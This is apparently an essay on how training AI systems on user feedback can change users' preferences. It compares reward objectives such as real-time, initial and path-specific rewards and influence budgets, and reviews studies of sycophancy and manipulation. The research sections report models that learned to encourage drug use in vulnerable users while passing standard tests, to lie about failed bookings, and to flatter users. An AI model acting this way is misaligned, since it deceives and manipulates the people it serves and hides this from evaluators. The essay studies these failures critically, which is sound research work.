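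Using an outside standard departs from common practice. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most do not define values and use little besides preferences to represent them. They drew the papers from work citing four influential articles, three of them about training on human feedback, so the finding describes one research tradition better than the whole field.

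Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several norms for a general-purpose assistant. It should admit uncertainty about what a person wants and avoid assuming that her preferences in one setting apply in another. When options are hard to compare, it should help her make an informed choice without trying to optimise her life. It should let her values change through reflection or experience, without manipulating or restricting them. It should also respect other people's interests.

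A human assistant has similar duties. If you employ someone to manage your diary, she shouldn't quietly cancel your dinners with friends so that you have more time for her. You could object to this without a theory of friendship, and your objection would still be valid even if you came to enjoy the extra time with her.

### What to ask the raters

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that RLHF already works partly this way, although developers describe it as learning preferences. Developers often ask raters how well an answer follows the user's instructions, or whether it is truthful or harmless. To answer, raters must judge *goodness of a kind*, meaning how good something is as an example of its type. A rater who dislikes opera can still judge whether an answer about Verdi is accurate.

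The wording of the question could therefore change what the companion app learns. Suppose the woman says goodnight because she is going out to meet friends. Reply A says that the app will be lonely without her. Reply B wishes her a good evening. With invented numbers, the company might get these results from a hundred users:

| Question | For A | For B | Reward gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply do you prefer? | 60 | 40 | 0.41 |
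| Which reply suits a companion service whose user is leaving to meet friends? | 20 | 80 | −1.39 |

The company might train separate reward models on the two questions and add the scores. With equal weights, the total gap is about −0.98, so training favours B. But suppose that after a year 90 of the 100 users prefer A, because they have grown attached to an app that seems to miss them. The first gap rises to 2.20, while the second stays the same because nobody has changed their mind about what suits a companion service. The total becomes 0.81, so training now favours A.

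A fixed weight therefore fails when users' preferences have shifted a long way, which is when the company most needs the second question. A safer rule is to reject replies that breach the norm and use preferences only to choose among the rest, which fits Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' description of norms as constraints. But the company then has to decide what counts as a breach, and training will still exploit any mistakes in the model that predicts breaches. Users' judgements of the role may also shift with their affection for the app, in which case asking a better question won't be enough.

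The choice of raters matters as well. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, averaging their judgements will teach the system that the insult is harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest developers might consult the people most exposed to a harm, or even let the strongest objection determine the outcome. But the heaviest users of a companion app, who have the most experience of it, are also the people it has influenced most. A sensible panel would include them alongside former users, and probably some of their friends and relatives.

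Smart and colleagues worry about developers who replace human raters with language models. This approach is affordable because a model can apply a written norm to millions of replies, but it gives people fewer chances to say that the norm is wrong.

### Whether the negotiators have adapted too

The same problem may seem to arise for the people who negotiate the norms, since their preferences were also shaped by their past. Sen's labourer expects little, so he might sign an agreement that leaves him with one and a half meals a day and think he had done well.

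The same could happen to the app's users. Suppose an evening with friends was worth 6 to the woman when she signed up, so she would have refused any terms that gave her less. If she has since lost touch with them and an evening alone is worth 1, terms worth 2 now benefit her. An agreement that benefits everyone compared with today can therefore reward the company for making her worse off.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that mutual benefit isn't enough. They discuss one account of fairness that requires everyone to gain relative to a fair starting position in bargaining. They are more sympathetic to another, which requires developers to justify a system's standards to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. They also allow norms that people would hypothetically agree to, without actual negotiation. This brings back the problem of idealisation, because somebody has to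 decide what the hypothetical negotiators want.

Negotiation still has an advantage over relying on one person's preferences, because people in a mixed enough group have been influenced in different ways. The woman may have stopped minding a reply that plays on her guilt, but her sister, a former user and a man who has never tried the app probably still mind it. They also don't have to agree on how much friendship matters, only that a companion service should let people leave.

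This protection disappears if nearly everyone has adapted in the same way. In a society where most people had grown up with such apps, the negotiators might see nothing wrong with a reply that makes users feel guilty for going out. Nussbaum could still object that people were losing the ability to live with one another, but someone who relies on negotiated norms alone could object only if an earlier generation had written that objection into the rules. To guard against this, negotiators could treat a short list like Khader's as a minimum and negotiate everything above it.

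### What the company owes the woman

On this view, the woman's rating is good evidence about what she enjoys but weak evidence about how her life is going. The company can train the app well without determining how her life is going. It should require the app to be honest, to let her go when she says goodnight, and to do nothing that makes it harder for her to see other people. Among replies that meet those requirements, it should favor the ones she likes.

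These rules apply whether or not she endorses her preference, and whether or not anyone can trace how it formed. They would have protected her starting on the first evening, before she had any preference that the company could discount.

They don't entitle the company to withhold the app from her tonight for her own good. If she seems to have lost all human contact, someone could ask her about it, as Khader recommends, and should be open to learning that she hasn't. She may, for example, ring her brother every Sunday.

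## Whether to score by preferences held before or after the influence

In 1978 the economists Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman asked whether firms advertise too much. They first had to decide which tastes to judge by, because a successful campaign changes them. Suppose a customer would pay up to £20 for a bottle of scent before the campaign and up to £30 after it, and the shop charges £25. Buying it leaves him £5 worse off by his earlier taste and £5 better off by his later one.

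Dixit and Norman tried both standards and found that, under either, a monopolist advertises too much if its advertising raises the price. A perfume monopolist that has set its advertising budget to maximise profit would lose almost nothing by cutting it slightly, because the last pound it spent brought in only about a pound. The price would also fall a little. If the firm sells 1,000 bottles and the price falls by 10p, its customers gain about £100, judged by the tastes the campaign gave them. Judged by their earlier tastes, they gain more, because a few of them also stop buying perfume they would once have thought overpriced.

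We don't have to choose between the standards when they agree, but here they agree only about a small cut. They can disagree about whether the campaign should have happened at all. Franklin Fisher and John McGowan also objected in 1979 that each comparison holds tastes fixed, and so leaves out any extra satisfaction the campaign gave to someone who now loves the scent. To include it, we would have to compare his satisfaction before and after the campaign, each judged by the tastes he had at the time.

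Judging by later preferences resembles a familiar excuse for changing someone without asking, "you'll be glad I did it". The philosopher Dana Howard wrote about the limits of this excuse in 2015. It is weak when the change itself produces the gladness. Suppose a couple are deciding whether to move from Leeds to Norway when their son is four. He will probably grow up to be glad of whichever choice they make, so they can't use his later gladness to decide. A child whose parents vaccinate him will also be glad later, but the vaccine doesn't cause him to dislike measles, so his later opinion is better evidence. The woman's gladness about the companion app could be of either kind.

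### A model in which preferences can change

Carroll and colleagues formalize the choice between earlier and later preferences. Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the situations that can arise, the actions open to the system, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a single function that gives each step a reward. Carroll and colleagues' *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, adds a person's cognitive state, written θ, which includes anything that affects how she scores a step, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ.

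Earlier papers analysed ways to stop systems from manipulating preferences. The DR-MDP gave researchers a common formalism for comparing the objectives behind these proposals, and some later work on preference change builds on it.

In a DR-MDP, a person in one state can score steps that would occur while she was in another. For example, a man who dislikes conspiracy theories can say today that he wouldn't want to see them even if he came to believe them. A designer who treats the person's state, θ, as one more feature of the situation and uses a single reward function still has to decide whether the person's earlier or later state should score each step.

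Sometimes the person would rate the same policy (a rule for choosing actions) best in every state they could reach. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous, and the designer has to choose which state's scores to use. They compare eight objectives. In the table, x(t) is what happens at step t, θ(t) is the person's state at that step, H is the number of steps, and R(x; θ) is the score that someone in state θ gives to x. Sums run over all H steps, and inaction means the system does nothing.

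| Objective | What the system aims for | Rationale | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Highest Σ R(x(t); θ(t)) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Highest Σ R(x(t); θ(H)) | People judge better with hindsight | Rewards anything that secures approval at the end |
| Initial | Highest Σ R(x(t); θ(0)) | If later changes don't count, the system should have no reason to cause them | Lock-in, and sometimes influence as well |
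| Natural-shifts | Highest Σ R(x(t); θ), averaged over the states θ likely at step t under inaction | Preferences can develop, but not because of the system | Can still reward influence, and gives up on helping people improve on their natural development |
| Constrained real-time | Highest Σ R(x(t); θ(t)) among policies that leave the development of θ as it would be under inaction | Rules out influence altogether | Often leaves only inaction |
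| Myopic | Highest R(x(t); θ(t)) for the current step alone | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | Some influence pays at once, and the system can do less |
| Privileged | Highest Σ R(x(t); θ) for one θ that the designer chooses | One state, perhaps a calm and informed one, judges best | Someone has to choose it, and the system may move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every reachable θ scores at least as high as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one θ without costing another | No version of the person should lose because the system exists | Any version can veto a policy, so often only inaction is left |

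Several of these correspond to positions in the philosophical debate. Real-time reward counts preferences as people now hold them, final reward formalises "you'll be glad I did it", and privileged reward covers idealised preferences, including Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. Carroll and colleagues think the usual form of RLHF for language models is close to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters the rater or hides its own mistakes can then score well, which would help explain *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

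### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his natural state. The original Bob gives the first such step a score of −100. The converted Bob gives every later one +100. If inaction earns 0, converting Bob and keeping him converted for H steps earns

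−100 + 100(H − 1)

in real-time reward. Over two steps this comes to 0, the same as leaving him alone. Over three steps it is 100, and over thirty it is 2,800, so a system that plans more than two steps ahead does best by converting him. Under final reward one step is enough, because the converted Bob scores his own conversion at +100.

The original Bob presumably objects to spending years as a conspiracy theorist, but real-time reward uses his opinion only for the steps at which he still exists, and the system can cut those to one. A defender of the objective could say that −100 understates his objection, and that his first-step score should be more negative the more years are at stake. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to win again, and the original Bob could lower his in response, without end. There is also no agreed way to tell whether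 100 points mean as much to one Bob as to the other, which was the difficulty with the scent.

Their first theorem shows that the example doesn't depend on these particular numbers. It covers cases with two cognitive states, where a single action moves the person irreversibly from the first to the second and every action has a predictable result. Suppose the system can earn a higher long-run average score from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged person, with each version scoring by her own preferences. If the system plans far enough ahead, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change her. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who can change back, but the same thing happens to him.

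Having systems plan only a short way ahead, as these results might suggest, stops some kinds of influence but encourages others. It helps when influence is slow or lowers the system's reward at first. A company could, for example, train its app on single replies instead of on months of conversation. But short planning encourages influence that is rewarded immediately. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait gets an immediate click but leaves the user disillusioned with everything the site recommends. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead accounts for the disillusionment and chooses proper news. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

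### Giving the influenced person a smaller say

A designer who distrusts the converted Bob, but doesn't want to ignore him, could multiply his scores by a weight w between 0 and 1. Converting him then earns

−100 + 100w(H − 1)

and beats inaction once H exceeds 1 + 1/w. With a weight of 0.1, the two are level at 11 steps and conversion pays from the 12th. With a weight of 0.01, it pays from the 102nd. If inaction earns nothing, any fixed positive weight only postpones the incentive, and a companion app that talks to someone every night will reach 102 steps before the end of spring.

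The result changes if the original Bob gets something out of being left alone. Carroll and colleagues retell the example with a different story and identical mathematics, and there inaction earns 10 a step. The earliest horizon at which conversion pays is then quite different for small weights:

| Weight on the converted Bob's scores | Inaction earns 0 | Inaction earns 10 a step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 steps | 3 steps |
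| 0.5 | 4 steps | 4 steps |
| 0.2 | 7 steps | 13 steps |
| 0.1 | 12 steps | Never |
| 0.01 | 102 steps | Never |

In the long run, the system gains from converting Bob only if the converted Bob's average score, after the discount, is higher than the original Bob's average score for being left alone. A small enough weight can therefore permanently remove the incentive to convert him, provided that people already value their lives without the system's influence and that the designer knows how high an influenced person's scores can get. The second condition is hard to meet. If the system finds a way to make the converted Bob score each step at 1,000, a weight of 0.1 is no longer small enough to remove the incentive.

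The designer also can't learn where zero is from comparisons between answers. Under the Bradley-Terry rule only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score of both Bobs fits the data equally well. This wouldn't change which policy is best in ordinary training over a fixed number of steps, but it does when one Bob's scores count for less than the other's. That weighting is therefore a weak safeguard, because its effect depends heavily on an arbitrary constant. In the version where inaction scores 0 and the weight is 0.1, for example, adding 10 to every score moves the point at which conversion becomes worthwhile from the 12th step to the 102nd.

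Setting the weight to zero protects Bob as long as he is content, but it can fail if he is miserable. If he scores each step of inaction at −10, turning him into someone whose scores don't count incurs a single penalty of 100 and then stops the losses, so from the 11th step the total is higher than with inaction. The designer can prevent this by having the original Bob score the later steps as well, which is initial reward. But this also ignores whatever a person has learned since the influence began. The woman may have discovered through the app that she likes talking about books, and a system that discards all her later ratings cannot take that into account.

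### Keeping to the first preferences

Initial reward works well for Bob if the company learns his preferences before his conversion to conspiracy theories, because the system then leaves him alone. If the company learns them afterwards, the system keeps showing him the theories and tries to convert him again if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar danger in therapy. Charlie initially approves of some unhealthy ways of thinking, and a chatbot trained on his first ratings encourages them, even though he would have come to question them.

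A company could avoid some lock-in by collecting new ratings from time to time. But once a system has kept someone in a state, he may ask to stay in it, so the new ratings will confirm the old ones. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a way to update for a whole society with little new data. The method first learns a small set of basic reward functions from many people's comparisons, and describes each person by the weight she gives each one. Later, a new group answers a few of the original questions, and the system estimates only their weights. Models of individual people then rank possible answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. So far the method is a proof of concept with simulated people from different centuries.

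In Freedman's test the jury has equal numbers of jurors from each period, so earlier and later values both get votes. This is a sensible compromise when values have changed through argument and experience. But the method treats all changes alike, whatever caused them. If companion apps had made most people indifferent to friendship, the new jurors would vote with that indifference, and each update would add more of them. It would also be hard for the jury to represent a new value that no mixture of the original reward functions can express.

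Initial reward can even cause the kind of change it was supposed to prevent. The paper adapts an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it. Derek's initial preferences give poetry a high score, so the best policy by those preferences is to push him into it and keep him there, even though the new Derek scores each step at −10. The change in his preferences is a side effect of getting him to write poems, not the system's objective.

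Some people will think the assistant is right to help at first, because Derek said he wanted this even if it made him less happy, and a friend might respect him by helping. The objection is stronger after fifty steps, when he has tried the life, knows more about it than he did before, and asks to stop. It is hard to defend an assistant that then carries on for the sake of his earlier self.

Under natural-shifts reward, the system also pushes Derek into poetry, because he would have kept wanting it without the assistant. Under final reward, the best policy is to encourage him at every step except the last, so that his ambition returns in time for him to approve of the years he hated as a poet. Under real-time reward, the system leaves him alone. Real-time reward therefore gives a sensible result for Derek but a bad one for Bob, while initial reward, if learned in time, does the reverse. A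 designer therefore can't settle the matter by deciding that earlier preferences always count, or that later ones do.

### Doing nothing as the standard of comparison

A designer can limit how far the system changes a person instead of deciding how much each version of that person counts. The designer then has to define what it means not to change someone, since people's preferences develop anyway. The usual answer is an *inaction baseline*, or how the person's preferences would have developed had the system done nothing. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from this baseline, including an unintended one.

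Constrained real-time reward allows the system to serve the woman's preferences in any way, as long as they develop exactly as they would have without it. In most of the paper's examples, this leaves inaction as the only acceptable policy. An app that talks to someone every night probably could not satisfy the rule.

ParetoUD permits influence that every version of the person prefers to inaction. It applies to cognitive states the approach that Dixit and Norman applied to tastes, looking for changes that are improvements by every relevant standard. It recommends leaving both Bob and Derek alone. But it also rules out a policy if the person would prefer inaction in any state the system could bring about, even one that never occurs. Suppose an app could either help a smoker quit or intensify his craving. With the intensified craving, he would rate quitting below inaction, so the rule forbids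 the app to help him quit. *Constructive Alignment* criticises the rule as so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing. Inaction always satisfies the first condition, because the rule only compares policies with inaction.

Preferring inaction is also a substantive choice. Left to herself, the woman might have spent the bad winter learning to expect nothing from anyone, and a system that kept to the baseline would have let that happen. In other cases it isn't clear what inaction would be. A news site has to put something at the top of the page. For the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues stipulate that the default is proper news, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. For a companion app, inaction could mean not replying, replying blandly or never having existed, and each would probably have left the woman with a different set of preferences by spring.

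The company would have to estimate the baseline in any case, because it can't observe what didn't happen. A randomised trial, like the experiments in which people messaged an AI or a stranger, would give it only an average effect. That may be enough to set a limit on average influence, but not to decide which of this woman's present preferences to serve.

### Removing the reward for changing people

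Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, suggest leaving the system free to affect people's preferences but not rewarding it for doing so. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. For example, few people want to write down which political beliefs a recommendation system should reward, but most would rather the system didn't try to change people's beliefs.

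Their method separates an action's direct effect on the woman's ratings from its effect through changes in her preferences. Suppose the app tells a good joke. The woman enjoys it, which raises her rating directly. The joke may also make her slightly fonder of the app, which raises her later ratings. A *path-specific objective* counts only the first effect. To calculate it, the designer estimates how the woman's preferences would have developed under some default behaviour, then scores the app's actions as if her preferences had developed that way.

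In a small example, a system is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but someone is standing on the short route, and the system can push her into a river. An ordinary system pushes her in and collects 10. The path-specific system scores its plans as if she will stay where she is, so pushing her gains nothing and it takes the long route. If she falls in for some other reason, it takes the short route.

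This flexibility is useful when people's preferences change on their own. If the woman's friends move away and she wants more company, the app can respond. But the system responds the same way to a change it caused by accident. Farquhar and colleagues also tested a version that makes a random move one time in ten. These moves sometimes knock the person into the river, and the system then takes the short route. Likewise, an app that had made the woman dependent by mistake would cater to her dependence the next evening.

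Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is *stable*, meaning side effects are unlikely to do harm. They tested the method in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Path-specific scoring slowed the drift in users' tastes without much loss of accuracy. It didn't stop the drift, because an accurate system shows users more of what they already like, and in the simulation that is enough to change their tastes. Even random recommendations changed tastes a little.

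The simulated users drifted because the researchers built them that way, so the experiment can't show how real people behave. It does show that a system can change people without having an incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues doubt that many real settings are stable, which is why they count side effects as influence. A setting where someone talks every night with the same very patient listener seems unlikely to be stable.

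The estimate the method needs is also hard to get. Beyond a single step, experiments generally can't separate the part of an effect that passes through the person's preferences from the rest. The designer has to simulate how preferences change or make strong assumptions about it. She can instead use a simple rule, such as scoring everything by the preferences the person has now, but that is close to initial reward and risks treating Derek the same way.

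### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that systems will change people and proposes to limit how much. At each step, the designer measures the gap between the preferences she expects the person to have with the system and those she expects under a baseline. The system may then do whatever best serves the person's well-being, subject to two limits:

gap(1) + gap(2) + … + gap(T) ≤ B

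gap(t) ≤ δ at every step t

Here B is a budget for the whole period and δ is a cap for each step. The proposal includes no experiments and does not specify B, δ, or how to measure the gap. Its attraction is that a designer could set a tight budget for an app that people use alone every night and a loose one for a spell checker.

As written, the formula for the cap in *Constructive Alignment* limits how far the person may be from the baseline at any time. The paper describes the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula would allow a system to take her all the way to that limit in one evening.

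The budget has a different fault. It keeps counting a change long after the change is over. Suppose we place the woman's interest in cooking on a scale from −1 to +1, and in the first week the app raises it by 0.1, where it stays. The gap is then 0.1 every week, so a budget of 3 runs out after 30 weeks, although the app has done nothing since the first. A school that gave a girl a lifelong love of Bach would exhaust any budget if we counted for long enough. Counting only new movement would correct both faults.

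Comparing expected preferences can also miss large changes, because expected preferences are averages. Suppose an app is equally likely to move someone from 0 to +1 or from 0 to −1. Her expected position is still 0, so the app has used none of its budget, though it is certain to change her drastically. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence avoids this by comparing the whole range of possible outcomes with the range under inaction.

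Even a perfect measure of distance would score a change of 0.1 the same whether flattery or good advice caused it. *Constructive Alignment* therefore adds further constraints. One forbids the system from increasing the factual errors on which a person's preferences rest. This rules out lies, but not flattery that leaves her beliefs unchanged. Another requires that the person doesn't reject what happened when she judges it at the end of the period. She judges by the preferences she has then, so an app that had won her over completely would pass. The limits on influence have to prevent an app from winning her over in this way.

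### What these rules would do to teaching and therapy

Teachers and therapists change what people want, often on purpose. A rule that would forbid their work is too strict, unless we have reason to hold machines to a different standard. The machine might be a tutoring program that could give a bored twelve-year-old a taste for geometry, or a therapy chatbot whose client has panic attacks and no longer wants to leave his flat.

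Constrained real-time reward forbids both the geometry and the therapy. It requires the boy to stay as bored as he would otherwise have been, and the client to stay as keen to remain at home. ParetoUD forbids the geometry because the boy, while bored, would prefer inaction. It could also forbid the therapy, even though the client asked for help and will probably be glad of it. Treatment for panic often involves facing what one fears, and halfway through, on a crowded bus, the client may sincerely wish he had never started. If he then scores the whole course below inaction, that score alone rules it out.

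Path-specific objectives suit the tutor better. The designer can reward correct proofs and treat the boy's interests as delicate. The program then has no incentive to make him love geometry, though it may still do so by teaching well, as a school might. The drawback is that the program also has no incentive to choose an inspiring lesson over dull drill if both produce the same proofs.

Changing what the client wants is a large part of the therapist's treatment. If the designer treats his wants as delicate, the chatbot isn't rewarded when he starts to want a walk in the park. If she doesn't, the chatbot can get its reward by making him content to stay at home, much as Alice's assistant made her content to eat badly. The designer could reward a narrower result, such as fewer panic attacks, but the client may also have very few if he never goes out.

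The therapist's influence is justified mostly because the client asked for this change beforehand and can stop. His request is an earlier preference about how his later preferences should develop, and none of the eight objectives treats such preferences separately. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express them only indirectly and suggest extending it. Giving weight to the request would let the designer distinguish the client from Bob, who made no such request. It wouldn't settle the matter for the boy, since twelve-year-olds don't usually ask to be taught geometry, or for Derek, who might well have asked for poetry.

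An influence budget can handle the boy's case if the designer chooses the right baseline. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that in education the program might be compared with a human tutor instead of with inaction. If a good tutor would also have interested the boy in geometry, the program uses none of its budget by doing so. It uses a lot if it makes him so fond of it that he won't work with anyone else. The paper also grants that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone is already being seriously harmed, as in addiction. A competent human therapist would be the obvious baseline in that case.

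This seems the most workable of the proposals, but it depends on an outside standard. The designer has to decide what a good tutor or therapist would do, and will find most of the answer in the norms of those professions. Those norms exist partly because people argued for a long time about which ways of changing a pupil or patient are acceptable. A companion app has no such profession to copy, so the nearest model may be a good friend. A friend who spent every evening of a hard winter with the woman would certainly change what she wanted, but probably wouldn't leave her with no wish to see anyone else.

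## Whether training on feedback changes the people who give it

An objective that rewards a system for changing people is a serious practical problem only if systems trained on feedback do change them. For the companion app to produce the preferences its company later trains on, training has to favour replies that influence users, users have to rate those replies highly, and the influence has to change what users want for long enough to affect their later ratings. Researchers have tested the training and the ratings much more thoroughly than any lasting change in what people want.

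### When training rewards agreement

The best-understood effect is sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse questions that reveal a false belief, such as the belief that muscle turns into fat if you stop exercising. The model can go along with the belief or correct it. They treat RLHF as a reweighting of the answers the model already gives, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to

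(old probability) × exp(βr)

Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training pressure. The model becomes more sycophantic exactly when exp(βr) is higher on average among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. When β is small, comparing the average rewards is enough.

Suppose a model agrees with the false belief in 20% of its answers, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every correcting one. Training raises the share of agreeing answers to 40% with β at 1, and to 83% with β at 3. If the model had agreed in 0.1% of its answers, the share would reach just 2% with β at 3. Training can therefore do little harm, at least at first, if the model rarely agrees with false beliefs.

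Training on rewards learned from raters' choices can make a model less sycophantic even when raters usually prefer agreement. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the average reward depends on the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one, so an answer that loses badly can outweigh several that win narrowly. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are pleasant and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet the average log-odds is about −0.09, and very gentle training makes the model slightly less sycophantic. Stronger training has the opposite effect. With β at 1, a model that started by agreeing half the time ends up agreeing 57% of the time, because training nearly eliminates the fawning answers and makes the pleasant ones more common.

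Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They generated 128 answers to each question in a large set of trivia and general-knowledge questions, instructing the model to go along with the mistake in half of the answers and to correct it in the other half. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The team then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. A model trained by RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

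These reward models still scored the correction higher on most questions. They are smaller than many that companies use, and they may partly have been responding to the warmer style of the agreeing answers. But the prediction held in both directions, which is good evidence that the mechanism is real.

However, a system can agree with someone without changing them. A man who thinks muscle turns into fat will probably still think so after a sycophantic answer, so the answer matched his view but didn't produce it. If the companion app agrees with the woman that her friends are selfish, it may harden her opinion or leave it as it was, and the reward would be the same either way.

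Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest penalty that would stop RLHF from making a model more sycophantic. In the example with the one-point gap, the penalty takes one point off every answer that agrees with the user. It applies only when the user's belief is false, so the company would have trouble using it on the woman's preference for the app, which is not true or false in that way.

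They suspect that sycophancy is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, since a rater may believe a mistake in the question. They haven't tested this, but a company that trains on its users' ratings collects its data this way.

### Training on users who are easy to manipulate

Researchers have also used simulations to study behavior beyond sycophancy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played its users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The team trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process several times.

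In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them, so the model learned to do so. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing, and the model learned to claim it had made the booking.

Most real people would not approve of a therapist recommending drugs, so the team ran a version in which only 2% of the users rewarded such replies. The model learned to identify those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, but gave everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. The resulting model looked no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the tests included no users of the kind it had learned to exploit.

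The team tried two remedies. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. It couldn't give users the trip they wanted, so it tried to make them want it less. Alice's assistant did much the same when it soothed her worries about her health instead of helping her to eat well.

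Another setting was designed to reward influence directly. Users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If they did, they enjoyed it and gave the model's later messages better ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users tried the harmful activity. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic.

These experiments are good evidence that a model trained with an ordinary method will learn to manipulate users if they reward it for doing so. They cannot show how many real users do, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. Models from another family, one of them more than three times as large, also learned the harmful behaviour. The team saw no more harm when they trained over as many as ten steps of conversation than over one or two. But the longer training was unstable, so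 this result is weak evidence about what a better method would do in apps that people use for months.

Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to mislead human raters about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. *Who's in Charge?* tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model sometimes gave a higher score to the reply that was more likely to distort a user's beliefs or take over their decisions.

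In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the new version flattered users and endorsed almost anything they said. As Shapira and colleagues note, OpenAI explained publicly that training had given too much weight to short-term preferences. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this and other changes had weakened the reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it.

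The company had strong reason to investigate carefully, and its explanation fits the theory. But the update combined several changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The update was also available too briefly to show how months of such flattery would affect people's preferences.

### How people rate advice that takes their side

Training on feedback can teach a model to influence people only if people reward that influence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this with advice about personal conflicts. They first gave 11 widely used models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

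The team then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version of GPT-4o that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

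In the live conversations, people who received approval rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Yet they rated the quality of the chatbot's replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the team told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its approval affected their judgement just as much. A friendly tone made no difference to their judgement either. Labelling the companion app as an AI, or making it sound colder, may therefore do little to reduce its influence.

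These results are hard to interpret mainly because the experiments had no neutral version. In the live conversations, one chatbot was instructed to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from scolding. The researchers say readers often took neutral replies as approval, so a clean comparison may be hard to make.

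Participants rated the approving replies 9% higher than the harsh ones. That is a smaller gap than one might expect, since it is unpleasant when a chatbot tells you that you behaved unacceptably. But each participant saw only one version. A rater who compares two replies side by side, as in RLHF, might prefer the flattering one more strongly, or might recognize the flattery and not be swayed by it.

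### How people rate conversations they chose to have

*Who's in Charge?* examined how people use a chatbot outside experiments, where researchers don't choose it for them. Two of the paper's four authors were at Anthropic, and the study used the company's own models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during a week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or hand their personal decisions over to it.

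The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. However, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried some moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The risk was also higher when users were emotionally attached to the AI. A companion app has many attached users and deals mostly with relationships, so its rate of these risks would probably be well above the overall average for Claude.

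The researchers also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For each of the three kinds of risk, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe received a thumbs-up more often than average. Together with the results from Cheng and colleagues, this is fairly good evidence that people often reward replies that could mislead them or make their decisions for them.

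We can't tell from a thumbs-up whether the chatbot created the preference behind it. Users often began by asking for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong", and rarely disputed the answer. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a robust human wish to defer to someone else. If a user has always liked people who take her side, an app that does so satisfies an old preference. Someone who counts people's current preferences would have no reason to discount her rating, though someone who cares about her friendships might still regret what the app said to get it.

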